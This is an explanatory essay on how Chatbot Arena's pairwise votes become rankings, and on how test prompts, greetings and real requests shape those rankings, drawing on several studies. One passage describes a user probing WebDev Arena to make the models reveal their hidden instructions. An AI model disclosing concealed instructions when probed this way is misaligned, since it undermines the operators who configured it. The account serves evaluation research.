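# Test prompts and real requests in chatbot arena voting

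## How arena voting works and why people write the prompts

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people compare AI chatbots. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operators use the votes to rank the models. Researchers, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, began collecting votes in April 2023. The site became LMArena in 2025 and Arena in January 2026. Its founders say leading developers of language models widely cite its leaderboard.

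Visitors choose their own prompts. Some ask for help with a real task, such as translating a letter or fixing a program that will not run. Others pose a riddle to see which of the two models gets it wrong. Either way, the visitor casts one vote, and the basic scoring method counts both kinds of vote equally. What the ranking measures therefore depends partly on who visits the site and why.

### One vote from start to finish

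*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the first paper on the site, already describes the core of the procedure, in which a user asks two anonymous models the same question, votes, and then sees their names. The site collected about 30,000 votes in its first month. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller account of the site as it stood in early 2024.

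The visitor first accepts terms of use that let the operators publish the conversation. The text box is empty because the operators wanted a wide range of prompts and so supplied none. The site then picks two models and sends both the same prompt. It favours pairs of similar strength, since these take more votes to tell apart. The two answers appear side by side, and the visitor votes for one of them, presses "tie" or "both are bad", or keeps chatting until one model seems better. Most conversations were short, with an average of 1.3 turns. The site shows which models wrote the answers only after the vote, which is also known as a battle.

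Keeping the models' names secret matters because a visitor who knew them might vote based on brand. Under the page's rules, a vote would not count if a model's identity came out during the conversation. To enforce this, the operators used a keyword filter to remove conversations containing names such as GPT, Claude, OpenAI or Anthropic.

By January 2024 the site had gathered 243,329 conversations with votes from 90,051 users, or fewer than three per user on average. About 77% were in English.

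### From votes to scores

A single vote is only a record that one model beat another once. To get from there to a ranking, Chiang and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It gives every chatbot a score and ties the difference between two scores to the chance that one chatbot beats the other. If model A has score a and model B has score b, then

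P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 0.4 raises that to about 60%, and a lead of 1 raises it to about 73%. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change any prediction, so the paper fixes one model's score at zero and measures the others relative to it.

The scores are fitted to the votes. For any trial set of scores, the formula gives the probability of each result that occurred. The penalty for each vote is minus the logarithm of that probability, so it is small when the scores made the result likely and larger when the result is surprising. The final scores are those with the smallest total penalty. If there are only two models and A wins 60 of 100 votes, the penalty is smallest when A's lead is ln(60/40), about 0.41, and putting that lead back into the formula returns 60%. With 50 models there are over a thousand possible pairs,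 and each model gets a single score, chosen so that the scores fit all the pairs as well as possible.

Each score also gets a confidence interval. In the paper's approximate ranking, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own, so models with overlapping intervals can share a rank.

The site shows some pairs of models more often than others, so Chiang and colleagues divide each vote's penalty by the probability of drawing that pair. This makes the scores roughly what they would be if every pair had met equally often. The paper makes no similar adjustment for prompts, which do not appear in the formula and affect the scores only through the votes. If half the votes are on riddles, riddles make up half of what the score averages over.

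### Requests and tests

An organic request is a prompt someone writes because they want the answer or the finished work. An evaluator-style prompt is one someone writes mainly to learn how good the model is.

John Searle drew a similar distinction in *Speech Acts* (1969), where he treated asking a question as a special case of making a request. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy paraphrases him, someone who asks a real question requests information, while someone who asks an exam question requests that the hearer display knowledge. In *Expanding Searle's analysis of interrogative speech acts* (2020), the linguist Niels Møller Nielsen distinguishes the two by whether the asker already has the answer, as an examiner does.

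*Interrogatives, inquiries, and exam questions* (Gaszczyk, 2023) gives a more exact version, with two conditions for a proper exam question. The asker must have access to the answer and must not yet officially know whether the hearer knows it. A quiz-show host, for example, doesn't need to know the answers if they are on the sheet. Gaszczyk also allows exam questions to be commands ("Tell me when Caesar crossed the Rubicon!"), which is useful here because so many prompts are instructions.

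Besides exam questions, testers type prompts that have no correct answer. For example, someone might ask two models for a poem about autumn just to see which writes better. The wider term "evaluator-style" covers any prompt written mainly to judge the model.

Testers want an answer to grade, while people with organic requests want one to use. Flamini (2026), in *On asking*, argues that a person asks a genuine question only if they are trying to get the other party to answer it, and most test questions meet that standard.

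Evaluator-style prompts take several forms. The simplest is a question whose answer the visitor already knows, so they can judge two responses in seconds. One example that many people reuse is "how many r's are in strawberry?"

Other prompts are meant to make the models fail, such as a puzzle with one altered detail or a question that rests on a false assumption. People do much the same to each other in a story from a survey by the philosopher Lani Watson, which Flamini discusses. A teacher asks a disliked colleague what he thought of a suggestion from last week's meeting, knowing that he has not read the minutes, to embarrass him. Of those who responded, 62% judged that she had asked a question and 29% that she had not. An arena visitor with a trick question is similarly trying to expose a failure, but in two models at once. If both give the wrong answer, the honest vote is "both are bad",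 and the prompt has done little to distinguish them.

Greetings are harder to classify under these definitions. Borchmann (2020), in *The intentionality of questions*, notes that Searle held that a greeting has no propositional content, so a hearer has nothing in it to get right or wrong. Ordinary speakers seem divided too. In Watson's survey, respondents considered a case in which someone mutters "how are you" to a colleague in whose wellbeing she has no interest, and 38% judged it a question while 54% did not. A visitor who types "hi" to two unnamed models and then votes almost certainly did not need the reply, but can learn from it which model has the more pleasant manner. Most greetings that end in a vote are therefore test prompts, though a greeting that opens a conversation about a real problem counts as part of that request.

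People also invent tasks for the comparison. The sample prompts that Chiang and colleagues print include a request for a Python function that draws a Christmas tree out of asterisks, and another for a version of Hangman with a snowman, in which the user tells the model to "take a deep breath". Either might be homework, but both look like tasks someone made up to see what a model can do, with results that are easy to check at a glance.

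The last kind of prompt asks about the model itself, such as "who made you?". These questions try to uncover the model's identity, which the voting procedure depends on hiding. The filter should remove any conversation in which a model gives its own name, so these prompts produce fewer votes than the number of people who try them would suggest, though an evasive reply can still lead to a valid vote.

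### Hard cases

Whether a prompt is an organic request or an evaluator-style prompt depends on the writer's purpose, so the same words can be either. One of the printed battles opens with a multiple-choice question asking whether a plant's change between its haploid and diploid forms is an alternative life cycle, succession or an alternation of generations. This could be an organic request from a pupil doing homework or an evaluator-style prompt from a tester with a biology quiz and its answer key, and the text doesn't show which.

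A person's purpose in writing a prompt may also change their vote. In one battle, GPT-4-Turbo gave only the correct phrase, while the much smaller Llama-2-13B-chat gave the same answer with several sentences of explanation. A tester checking for correctness would vote for a tie. A pupil in a hurry may prefer the short answer, while one studying for an exam may prefer the long one. Chiang and colleagues use this battle as an example with no ground truth, where the winner depends on the evaluator's preference. That preference presumably depends partly on what the evaluator wanted the answer for.

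A translator who has a letter to deliver may send it to the arena both to get a translation and to see which model handles it better. A reasonable way to classify her request is to ask whether she would have needed the translation if there had been no models to compare. She would, so the request is organic. Her vote is also about as informative as an arena vote can be, since she has to deliver the translation she picks. A request from someone who is fairly sure of a fact and asks to make certain is also organic, because they want to rely on the reply even if they already have the answer.

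Now suppose the translator delivered the letter last month and sends it again today to try out a new model. She no longer needs the translation, and she can compare the new versions with her finished one. Her purpose makes this an evaluator-style prompt, but the letter is still real work, and votes on it may reflect a translator's needs better than votes on any number of riddles. Evaluator-style prompts can therefore be realistic, and a large share of them would harm a ranking less if most were old work tasks than if most were puzzles.

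Arena does not record why people write their prompts. Each entry in the 2024 data consists of the conversation with the two models and the vote, so anyone who wants to count test prompts and organic requests has to infer purpose from the text or from behaviour, such as sending the same line repeatedly. Both can mislead. A labeller who had only the text would probably label the translator's second letter an organic request.

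Chiang and colleagues come closest to sorting their visitors with a check for anomalous users, which examines votes but not prompts. It compares each of a person's votes with earlier votes on the same pair of models and flags people whose votes depart too far from the usual pattern. To test it, the researchers hand-picked 25 users whose inputs were repetitive or meaningless (such as typing "hi" 100 times) and added 25 ordinary users. At the stricter of two settings, the check flagged 14 people, 13 of them from the odd group, and missed the other 12 odd users. The researchers attributed the misses to users who did not always behave abnormally. Someone who tests models all day but votes sensibly would show no unusual voting pattern for the check to detect, and it should not flag them, since they have done nothing wrong.

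### What brings visitors to the site

Arena has two obvious attractions. Users can compare well-known models in a blind contest that reveals the names at the end, and they can do it for free. In early 2024 the operators offered more than 50 models, including commercial ones such as GPT-4, and said they made access free to encourage people to take part.

The comparison should attract mainly evaluator-style prompts, because people who come to judge models need something to judge them on. The site received between 1,000 and 2,000 votes a day in the months before the paper, with spikes when the operators added new models or updated the leaderboard. The spikes may reflect people coming to test the models, since a new model doesn't give them more everyday tasks, such as translating letters. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a new model might also attract people who want to use it for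 free.

Free access should attract organic requests from people who want help and would rather not pay for it. It is less clear how many of those requests end in a vote. The site also had a "direct chat" mode with no battle, and the paper cautions that a visit may not lead to a vote. In a battle, someone with an organic request has what they came for once the answers appear, while a tester still has to vote to find out which model was which. If this difference affects who votes, evaluator-style prompts will make up a larger share of the prompts that get votes than of all prompts, though the paper did not measure this. The terms of use may also reduce the share of organic requests, since people have good reason not to paste confidential work into a site that may publish it.

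Chiang and colleagues describe their prompts in the introduction as "accurately reflecting real-world LLM applications", but they are more careful in their discussion of limitations. There they expect their users to be mostly hobbyists and researchers who are eager to try out and evaluate the latest models, and they warn that this may bias the sample. They also note that nearly all the data comes from a chat window, which may not match how people use language models in production (inside working products and services) or in specialised fields. The mix of prompts could therefore differ from the mix in actual use.

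The more careful passage is the better guide, though it states an expectation rather than a finding, since the paper contains no survey of users. The paper does analyze topics, sorting prompts into 600 clusters, the largest of which holds only about 1% of the total. This is good evidence that the prompts are varied but weak evidence of why people wrote them, because a tester can ask about as many subjects as anyone else. Platforms that collect in-use votes try to avoid this problem by having people vote while they are already using a chatbot or code editor for something else.

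### Why the mix can change the ranking

People's reasons for writing prompts matter to the results if the order of the models, or the margin between them, depends on the kind of prompt. The margin does vary, at least across topics. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat on samples of 30 prompts per topic, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on Python game programming, 58.3% on travel planning and 53.3% on film recommendations. The samples are small, the judge was not a human voter, and the prompts were grouped by topic rather than by why people wrote them. Still, a site full of game-programming prompts would have shown a far wider gap between these two models than a site full of travel-planning prompts.

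In that case GPT-4 came out ahead on every topic, so the mix could alter only the size of its lead. With closer models it can alter who leads. Here is an invented example. Model A beats model B on 60% of evaluator-style prompts but on only 45% of organic requests, and there are no ties. If t is the evaluator-style share of the votes, A's overall win rate is

0.60 × t + 0.45 × (1 − t) = 0.45 + 0.15 × t

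A is ahead when this exceeds 0.50, which happens when t is greater than one third.

If 100 of 1,000 votes come from evaluator-style prompts, A wins 60 of those 100 votes and 405 of the 900 on organic requests. Its total is 465 wins, or 46.5%, so B leads. If the evaluator-style share rises to 50% while the models and voters' preferences stay the same, A wins 300 of the 500 votes on evaluator-style prompts and 225 of the 500 on organic requests. Its total is then 525 wins, or 52.5%, so A leads. A's Bradley-Terry score moves from 0.14 below B's to 0.10 above it.

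Collecting more votes would not resolve the disagreement between the two sites. With 10,000 votes, the margin of error on the win rate is about plus or minus one percentage point, so the first site's results would clearly favor B and the second's would clearly favor A. Both results would be correct for each site's own visitors. But a person choosing a model for everyday work would want the win rate for organic requests alone, which is 45%, and calculating it requires knowing which votes came from those requests.

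## How people choose prompts when they set out to test a model

Arena does not ask visitors why they wrote a prompt, so evidence on how testers choose theirs must come from elsewhere. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Habba and colleagues (2026) studied what they call "vibe-testing", in which people judge a language model informally by trying it on their own prompts. Some do this instead of reading the model's scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and others do both. The researchers surveyed users, collected published comparisons of models and ran an experiment on how the wording of a prompt affects which model wins.

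### What testers say they do

The researchers recruited the survey's 51 volunteers through posts on sites such as X and Reddit. About 47% described themselves as experts in AI or machine learning, another 47% had a technical background such as engineering, and the other 6% were somewhat technical. The researchers did not sample them from Arena voters or ask whether they had ever voted there, but the volunteers resemble the hobbyists and researchers whom Chiang and colleagues expected the site to attract.

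Of those who answered, 82% said they had vibe-tested a model, 14% were not sure and 4% said they had not. The survey's definition was broad enough to include judgements people make unconsciously while exploring a model. Someone who asks for help with an email and notices that the reply is clumsy would count, although the prompt was an organic request. Respondents also rated how often they experiment with a new model "just to see how it behaves", which is closer to evaluator-style prompting. About 80% chose 5 or higher on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (very often). Both results are probably higher than they would be among ordinary users, since people who never test models have little reason to fill in a survey about testing them.

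The survey also asked what people typically do when they test a model, and respondents could choose several answers. The most common answers were trying tasks from their own workflow (73.5%) and comparing the outputs of different models (65.3%). Almost half (49.0%) check the model's tone or personality, and 44.9% give it vague instructions to see how it handles them. About two in five (38.8%) keep a small set of personal test prompts, and the same share rerun a prompt to see whether the answers are consistent.

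More people improvise their tests than use fixed ones. When asked whether they had a regular set of prompts for new models, 51.1% said they improvised, 34.7% had a partly consistent set and 10.2% had a consistent one. Only 18.4% had a "golden prompt", a specific test they always use to judge a model quickly. Judging by the percentages, about 49 people answered these questions, so nine had a golden prompt. Even in a random sample of that size, the 38.8% who keep test prompts would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Workflow tasks still lead fixed tests by more than sampling error would explain, at least among people like these.

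The researchers asked for examples of the prompts but left them out of the published results to protect privacy, so readers cannot see whether the golden prompts are riddles or work tasks. Of those who answered, 48.9% refused to let their prompts be published, even anonymously. Their prompts may have contained confidential material, or they may not have wanted a good test to end up in a model's training data. Arena's terms let the operators publish conversations, so some testers may keep their usual prompts off the site and write different ones when they visit.

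### The choices behind a test prompt

To study actual tests, Itzhak and colleagues collected 40 public comparisons of models: 20 YouTube videos, 10 Reddit threads and 10 blog posts or news articles. Each had to name a model, describe at least one concrete test and include a subjective judgement of the result. Two language models picked out and labelled the tests, and the researchers checked the output. They then grouped their findings into seven choices that a tester makes about a prompt.

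| Choice | What the tester decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | What kind of work to set | Debugging, planning or summarising |
| Complexity | How many steps and requirements to include | A single question, or a long brief |
| Context | Whether to describe a concrete situation | A change to the tester's own codebase |
| Persona | Which role or audience to specify | An explanation for a beginner |
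| Missing detail | How much to leave unsaid | "Do something better" |
| Constraints | How strict to make the rules | No markdown, or a fixed output format |
| Reference material | Whether to supply something to work from | A pasted document or table |

The researchers chose the 40 comparisons for variety, so the collection is useful for identifying the kinds of choices people make, but not for estimating how common each one is. It also overrepresents people who test models for an audience, who may pick prompts that make a good video or article.

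The corpus lists a comparison of DeepSeek, ChatGPT and Qwen 2.5 that is probably *I tested ChatGPT o3-mini vs DeepSeek R1 vs Qwen 2.5*, from the consumer technology site Tom's Guide. Its nine prompts cover many subjects and include a puzzle about three light switches, a request for a Python script that simulates a basic bank, an analysis of *Hamlet* and a transport plan for a megacity. The writer, Amanda Caswell, presumably didn't need the transport plan. All three models seem to have solved the light-switch puzzle, and she gave that round to Qwen 2.5 for its presentation, because its answer was the easiest to follow.

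Itzhak and colleagues illustrate the choices with another prompt from Tom's Guide, which uses cooking as the setting for an explanation for a non-technical audience. The site also asked for an explanation of quantum computing for a 10-year-old in *I tested DeepSeek vs Qwen 2.5 with 7 prompts*. It made the same request in *I just tested Grok vs. DeepSeek with 7 prompts* but required an analogy about pizza. Specifying a child sets the persona, and requiring pizza adds a constraint that the tester can check.

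Some tests in the corpus would not fit into an arena battle. One YouTube video is titled *I Tried GPT-5 For A Week Here's What Happened*, while most arena conversations in early 2024 were short. Rerunning a prompt to check consistency is also awkward on Arena, because a new battle usually brings a different pair of models.

Missing details make arena prompts hard to sort by purpose. A tester may leave out details deliberately, to see whether the model asks for them or makes sensible assumptions, but someone in a hurry can write an identical prompt because they didn't think to include those details.

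### How rewriting a prompt can change the winner

Itzhak and colleagues next tested whether such choices affect which model people should prefer. They took 100 problems each from MBPP+ and HumanEval+, two benchmarks of short Python tasks, and wrote profiles of four imaginary users: a beginner student, an intermediate learner, an AI researcher and an advanced developer. Each profile described what the user would put in a prompt and what they would value in an answer.

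A language model then rewrote the problems as each user might have asked them. One original problem was to write a function that checks whether two numbers differ in exactly one bit. In the beginner's version, a statistics student asks for readable code, explanations that assume only basic Python, and small experiments to try afterwards. In the advanced developer's version, the user asks for the final code for a production service and a very brief note on how it works.

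The researchers also made control rewrites, which changed the wording without adding anything about the user. These show whether any rewording would have had the same effect.

To pick a winner, the researchers first ran the benchmark's automatic tests on both models' code. If only one model passed, it won. Otherwise, language models acting as judges compared the answers on seven qualities, such as clarity and fit with the user's workflow, weighted according to the profile. The judges compared every pair twice, swapping the order, to reduce any advantage from coming first.

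One matchup compared two OpenAI models, GPT-5.1 and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. On the MBPP+ problems, judged for the beginner, GPT-5.1 won 3% of comparisons with the original prompts, 6% with the control rewrites and 77% with the personalised rewrites. For the advanced developer, its win rate fell from 91% with the originals and 93% with the controls to 58% with the personalised rewrites.

The researchers' reading of the answers suggests why. GPT-5.1 often gave a short solution, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote long answers like a tutor's. The judges had information that the original prompts left out, which was that the user was a beginner, and GPT-OSS-20B's usual style happened to suit a beginner better. When the prompt asked for explanations, GPT-5.1 gave them too.

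Most of the change came from problems that both models solved. When the researchers counted all of those as ties, GPT-5.1's win rate for the beginner rose only from 2% to 10%, compared with the original 74-point rise. The other 66 points or so must therefore come from choices between two correct answers. The researchers take this check as evidence that such choices mostly do not cause the shifts, but that does not appear to hold for this matchup.

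A textbook problem submitted to Arena without context resembles the original prompts in this experiment. It doesn't specify the kind of answer the visitor prefers, so if both answers are correct, the vote depends largely on each model's usual style. People who need code for their own project have more reason to explain what it is for, so their votes may depend less on that style.

The exact numbers may be unreliable because the users were imaginary, all the tasks were single-turn coding problems, and GPT-5.1 was a contestant, a judge and the model that rewrote the prompts. When Qwen3-32B did the rewriting and GPT-5.1 no longer judged, GPT-5.1's win rate for the beginner rose from 4% to only 40%, which was not enough to take the lead. The paper suggests that the change of judges explains the smaller rise. But when the researchers kept GPT-5.1's rewrites and excluded both contestants as judges,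 the win rate was still 72%, so the change of rewriter probably mattered more. The effect also varied between models. When Qwen3-32B competed against the smaller Qwen3-14B, it won 54% for the beginner with either kind of prompt.

In a small check, six graduate students agreed with the language-model judges about 89% of the time on the original prompts. On the personalised prompts, they agreed with the judges 50% of the time and with each other only 40%. The researchers call this result inconclusive because there were few personalised items and the students found the long answers tiring and sometimes skimmed them. It is still unclear whether real beginners would have changed their minds as the judges did.

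### Personal tests that people reuse

Some people give every new model the same personal test, which makes the results easy to compare. In *Pelicans on a bicycle* (2024), the software developer Simon Willison introduced one of the best-known examples, the prompt "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle", and ran it on 16 models. SVG is an image format that describes a picture in code, so a model that produces only text can still draw. He chose the subject because he likes pelicans and was fairly sure that no such file was in the training data.

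Willison has kept using the pelican prompt since, and his blog has 161 posts under the pelican tag. In November 2024 he tried it on an experimental Gemini model, then asked the model to describe the result. It described an insect, possibly a bee or an ant, on a vehicle. According to a summary of his 2025 talk *2025 in LLMs so far, illustrated by Pelicans on Bicycles*, the test was a response to the pace of new releases and to his growing dissatisfaction with benchmark scores and leaderboards. He counted 30 significant releases in six months.

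Willison's pelican prompt tests how well a model can draw one odd scene in code, and anyone can judge the picture at a glance. Willison calls it a "deeply unscientific benchmark". In April 2026, *Qwen3.6‑35B‑A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican than Claude Opus* reported that a 21 GB model on his laptop had beaten Anthropic's new flagship, Claude Opus 4.7, at the task. One drawing is far too little evidence to establish that the laptop model was better in general.

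A famous test can also become useless if developers train their models to pass it. In July 2026 Willison described a check by Dylan Castillo, who asked seven models to draw eight animals on six kinds of vehicle, with three attempts at each combination. Castillo found that the models drew pelicans no better than other animals and bicycles no better than other vehicles. One model, GLM-5.2, did slightly better on a pelican riding a bicycle, but the difference was not statistically significant. These results suggest that the seven models were not trained to pass this test, but they don't show whether models are trained to pass other popular tests.

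Other personal tests depend on what the tester knows. When a mysterious model called gpt2-chatbot appeared on Chatbot Arena in April 2024, Willison asked it "Who is Simon Willison?" and questioned it about past speakers at DjangoCon, a conference for web developers. The model seemed to invent less and give more specific details than earlier models. He could easily check the answers, but most other visitors could not, and few would think to ask the questions. Tests like these would add little to a count of repeated questions in arena votes, even if the testers used them often.

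### Test prompts that copy real work

In December 2024 Willison tried WebDev Arena, a site from the Chatbot Arena team where people compare small web applications that two models have built from the same prompt. He adapted a prompt he had recently used to make a real tool, and asked for a page that would find all the headers in a piece of HTML. He specified plain HTML, CSS and JavaScript without the React library, but both models used React. He then asked for a page displaying the models' hidden instructions, and found that the site had told them to use React.

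Both prompts were written as tests, since he already had the tool and was trying out the site. But the first came from real work and included a technical requirement that the models failed to meet, while the second was a probe that few people would need in ordinary use. Calling both "test prompts" hides this difference, which matters if the votes are meant to reflect real use.

Prompts like the first are probably common, since trying tasks from their own workflow was survey respondents' most popular way to test a model. That answer covers both work that people still needed to do and finished work, like the letter the translator had already delivered, so the 73.5% is an upper limit on the share of respondents who typically test with old work. A labeller who mistakes old work for an organic request does little harm when the aim is to learn which model does that kind of work better.

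Tasks that testers have already finished are still an imperfect substitute for new work. Testers can choose the ones they remember best, perhaps often because an earlier model failed at them, and those may be harder or stranger than their usual work. They can also compare the answers with their own finished version, which makes errors easier to spot but may lead them to mark down a good solution that differs from it. They can vote after a quick look, whereas someone who has to use the code may discover a problem only when they run it.

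## Repeated test questions and greetings in Chatbot Arena votes

A test question that many people use is easier to find in arena data than a personal one because its wording recurs. In April 2025, the site's operator, LMArena, published *How Many User Prompts are New?*, a search for such repeats in 355,575 battles from May to December 2024.

### How many prompts are new

The study concerned one of the site's main selling points, which is that developers cannot train a model on questions that visitors have yet to write, as they can on the questions in a fixed benchmark. This protection works only if visitors keep writing new questions.

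To find repeats, LMArena used an OpenAI model to turn each prompt into an embedding, a long list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings. The similarity of prompts a and b is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom adjusts for the size of the numbers. Lists that point the same way have a similarity of 1, and unrelated lists have a similarity near 0. LMArena treated two prompts as duplicates if their similarity was 0.7 or higher. The team chose that threshold by reading pairs of prompts and judging when both were the same request.

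About 75% of each day's prompts had no duplicate from any earlier day. The share started at 100%, since the first prompts had nothing to match, and levelled off between 70% and 80% as the archive grew. Fewer than 1% of prompts matched a question in a popular benchmark.

The threshold can cause errors in both directions. Requests from two nurses for a cover letter may count as duplicates although each nurse needs her own letter, while a test question may count as new when a tester only replaces "strawberry" with another fruit. The comparison with earlier days also misses repeats within a day. If a visitor invents a riddle and sends it to ten pairs of models in one afternoon, all ten prompts count as new. The share of prompts that differ from one another is therefore lower than 75%.

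### Where the repeats come from

LMArena attributes many of the duplicates to greetings, shared test questions and people who send the same prompt several times. Variations of "hi" in different languages made up 2.1% of the data, or about 7,500 battles. Even if every one matched a greeting from an earlier day, they would account for only about 2 percentage points of the 25% of prompts that were not new.

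The shared test questions include "how many r's are in strawberry" and "what is bigger, 9.11 or 9.8", which users had found most models answered incorrectly. In the week of August 8, 2024, the share of new prompts fell sharply, and many of the most common prompts were versions of the strawberry question. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o at about the same time. The repeated strawberry questions are better evidence that new models attract testers than the traffic spikes Chiang and colleagues reported, because a new release gives people no practical need to count the letters in "strawberry". LMArena doesn't report what share of prompts were shared test questions, either that week or overall.

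Many duplicates were prompts that the same user sent more than once in a day. According to LMArena, these users ask a question, vote, then start a new battle with two new models and ask the same question again. This looks like testing, because someone with a real request usually has an answer after the first battle. However, a person who dislikes both answers might also try again.

The study does not establish how common this habit is, because its figures contradict each other. LMArena first says that 65% of prompts had been "previously seen" when it compared each one with all earlier prompts, including those from the same day. It then says that removing same-day repeats by the same user raises the share of "unique" prompts from 65% to 80%. If 65% of prompts had appeared before, only 35% could have been unique, so one of the two descriptions must be wrong.

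### Duplicates in the traffic to Cohere's models

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers outside the operators' team, measured duplication using traffic from Cohere, a company whose models compete on the site. Cohere receives every prompt that the site sends to those models, whereas Arena removes duplicates from the data it releases, which is why the paper used this source. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, and the paper criticises the site's treatment of smaller developers.

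The researchers took 197,217 single-turn conversations from November 2024 to April 2025 and looked for duplicates within each month, leaving out February for lack of data. Removing duplicates eliminated 20.14% of the prompts on average and 26.5% in March, the highest month. Prompts also recurred across months. In January, 7.3% of December's prompts appeared again word for word, or 9% counting near-duplicates, which the researchers defined as prompts with an embedding similarity above 0.95.

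The gap between the monthly loss and the carry-over suggests that much of the repetition is short-lived. People resend a prompt on the same day, or a question is popular for only a few weeks. Singh and colleagues worry about the repetition that lasts, because a developer who has last month's prompts can partly predict next month's.

Neither rate is a good estimate for the whole site. The rates could be too high because a battle between two Cohere models would put the same prompt in the company's log twice, even though the visitor typed it once, and Cohere had several private test models on the site in March. They could also be too low because a visitor who sends a question to ten pairs will get a Cohere model in only some of them, so many of that person's repeats won't be in the log. The log also covers requests to the models rather than votes, and some conversations may have ended without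 a vote.

LMArena's 25% and the 20% from Cohere's traffic measure different things, so neither confirms the other. LMArena used a much looser threshold and counted matches from earlier days. Singh and colleagues counted repeats within a month, including those on the same day. The two studies agree only that a substantial minority of prompts repeat.

### Strawberries and greetings in the 2025 votes

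Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 votes released by LMArena. Visitors cast these votes between April and July 2025 in battles among 53 models. While grouping the prompts by topic, the researchers found 205 copies of the strawberry question with only minor differences in wording (about 0.15% of the votes) and more than 1,000 prompts that contained only a simple greeting (about 0.7%).

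The strawberry question is too rare to distort the rankings much, although Jung and colleagues warn that a question submitted by so many people can do so. Each battle has two models, so the question's 205 votes provide 410 appearances, or about eight per model, while the average model in the dataset appeared more than 5,000 times. The question could change the order only of models that were almost tied.

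These counts are a lower bound on evaluator-style prompts, because a search for repeated text can't find one-off tests. A newly invented riddle, or an old work task sent to test a new model, appears once and looks like any other prompt. The survey by Itzhak and colleagues suggests that such tests are more common than shared ones, since about half of the respondents said they improvise. If evaluator-style prompts have a large effect on the ranking, it probably comes from these one-off tests.

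### What a vote on a greeting records

Users picked a winner for 79% of the greetings, even though two competent chatbots answer "hi" in much the same way and a tie seems the natural vote. Jung and colleagues consider these choices arbitrary and say that they add noise to the rankings. Across all votes in the dataset, users picked a winner only 72.5% of the time.

The 79% alone doesn't show that the choices were arbitrary. If people chose at random, wins on greetings would split evenly between the models, whereas if they liked warmer or shorter replies, the same models would keep winning. That preference would be real, but it would matter little to someone choosing a model to write code. Telling these explanations apart would require each model's win rate on greetings.

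The distinction has little effect on the scores. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes on other prompts, and greetings make up 0.7% of all votes. If users vote at random on greetings, A's overall win rate drops to 59.9%. If A wins every greeting, its rate rises to 60.3%. Arena multiplies Bradley-Terry scores by about 174 to get its published scale. On that scale, winning every greeting adds about 2 points to A's lead. At the 2.1% share that LMArena found in 2024, before any correction, it would add about 6 points. For comparison, Singh and colleagues calculate that a model with 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6.3 points.

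Extra votes reduce the standard error but not the effect of a consistent preference. Uncorrected votes on greetings could therefore matter for a model with tens of thousands of votes if users strongly favoured its style of greeting. The operators therefore have a reason to limit greetings, even though the effect is probably small.

### Votes on mathematics answers

Math questions show more clearly what people vote for, because many of them have a correct answer. Jung and colleagues started with 8,035 prompts that the dataset labels as mathematical and used GPT-5.2 to select the 2,773 with a definite, checkable answer. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash then separately judged whether each model's response was correct, and the researchers kept the 2,143 questions on which the two judges agreed.

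| Responses | Share of questions | How users voted |
|---|---|---|
| One correct, one wrong | 23% | Chose the correct one 74% of the time |
| Both correct | 67% | Picked a winner 56% of the time |
| Both wrong | About 10% | No separate figure |

When only one response was right, users failed to choose it 26% of the time. The researchers found these mistakes on complex formulas and on calculations that need precision, such as discounts, taxes and square roots. Some of these cases may have been ties rather than votes for the wrong response. Others may be errors by the two judges, which could both make the same mistake. Requiring the judges to agree probably also removed some of the hardest questions, on which users would likely do worse.

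The votes on pairs of correct responses are more informative about the ranking because there are so many of them. The percentages imply that users picked the only correct response about 365 times and chose between two correct ones about 800 times. So even on questions with a checkable answer, users expressed a preference between correct responses more than twice as often as they identified an error. Choices between correct responses also produced most of the change in winners in the coding experiment by Itzhak and colleagues.

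To find out what users preferred in those cases, Jung and colleagues had GPT-5.2 compare the responses and tag each one for six stylistic features. Of the winning responses, 50% were concise, 48% elaborated on the answer and 39% had a rich structure such as steps or tables. No single style dominated, as one would expect if some users wanted a quick answer and others an explanation.

The paired responses also had fewer features in common than responses paired at random. Their average overlap, the number of shared tags divided by the number of distinct tags across both responses, was 0.3 compared with 0.5. The researchers take this as a sign that one response won by standing out in style. Their case would be stronger if they had compared these pairs with pairs of correct responses that users declared a tie. A language model that tags two responses side by side may also focus on their differences.

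In the researchers' data, models that won more votes also tended to give more correct answers, with a rank correlation of 0.71 (1 means perfect agreement). The model minimax-m1 ranked 19th overall and first in mathematics, where it won 138 battles and lost 30, but it ranked fourth for accuracy.

Some prompts have no agreed answer, such as "Which country is right: Israel or Palestine?" A tester might ask this to see whether a model takes sides, while someone else might want support for a view they already hold. In 81 decisive votes on political or historical disputes, one response took a position and the other presented several views. The response that took a position won 54% of the time, which is too close to 50% to establish a preference. Testers and partisans may have preferred opposite kinds of response, but the votes don't record why each user asked.

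### Do testers judge better because they know the answer?

One argument for evaluator-style prompts is that testers who already know the answer vote more accurately. Someone who asks a chatbot to work out their tax bill may not know which of two figures is right.

The mistakes that Jung and colleagues found fit this argument. People calculate taxes and discounts because they need the result, and they would be the least able to spot an error. But users also made mistakes on complex formulas, which could just as easily come from testers with an old exam paper. The dataset doesn't record whether a user had the answer beforehand, so we can't tell how many of the 74% knew it. Votes on the strawberry question would allow a partial check, since nearly everyone who sends it knows the answer or can count the letters.

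Even if the argument is correct, the gain is limited. Knowing the answer helps a person pick the right response only when exactly one of the two models is right, which happened in 23% of these questions. Users failed to choose the correct response in 26% of those cases, so voters who always knew the answer would have changed about 6% of the votes (0.23 × 0.26).

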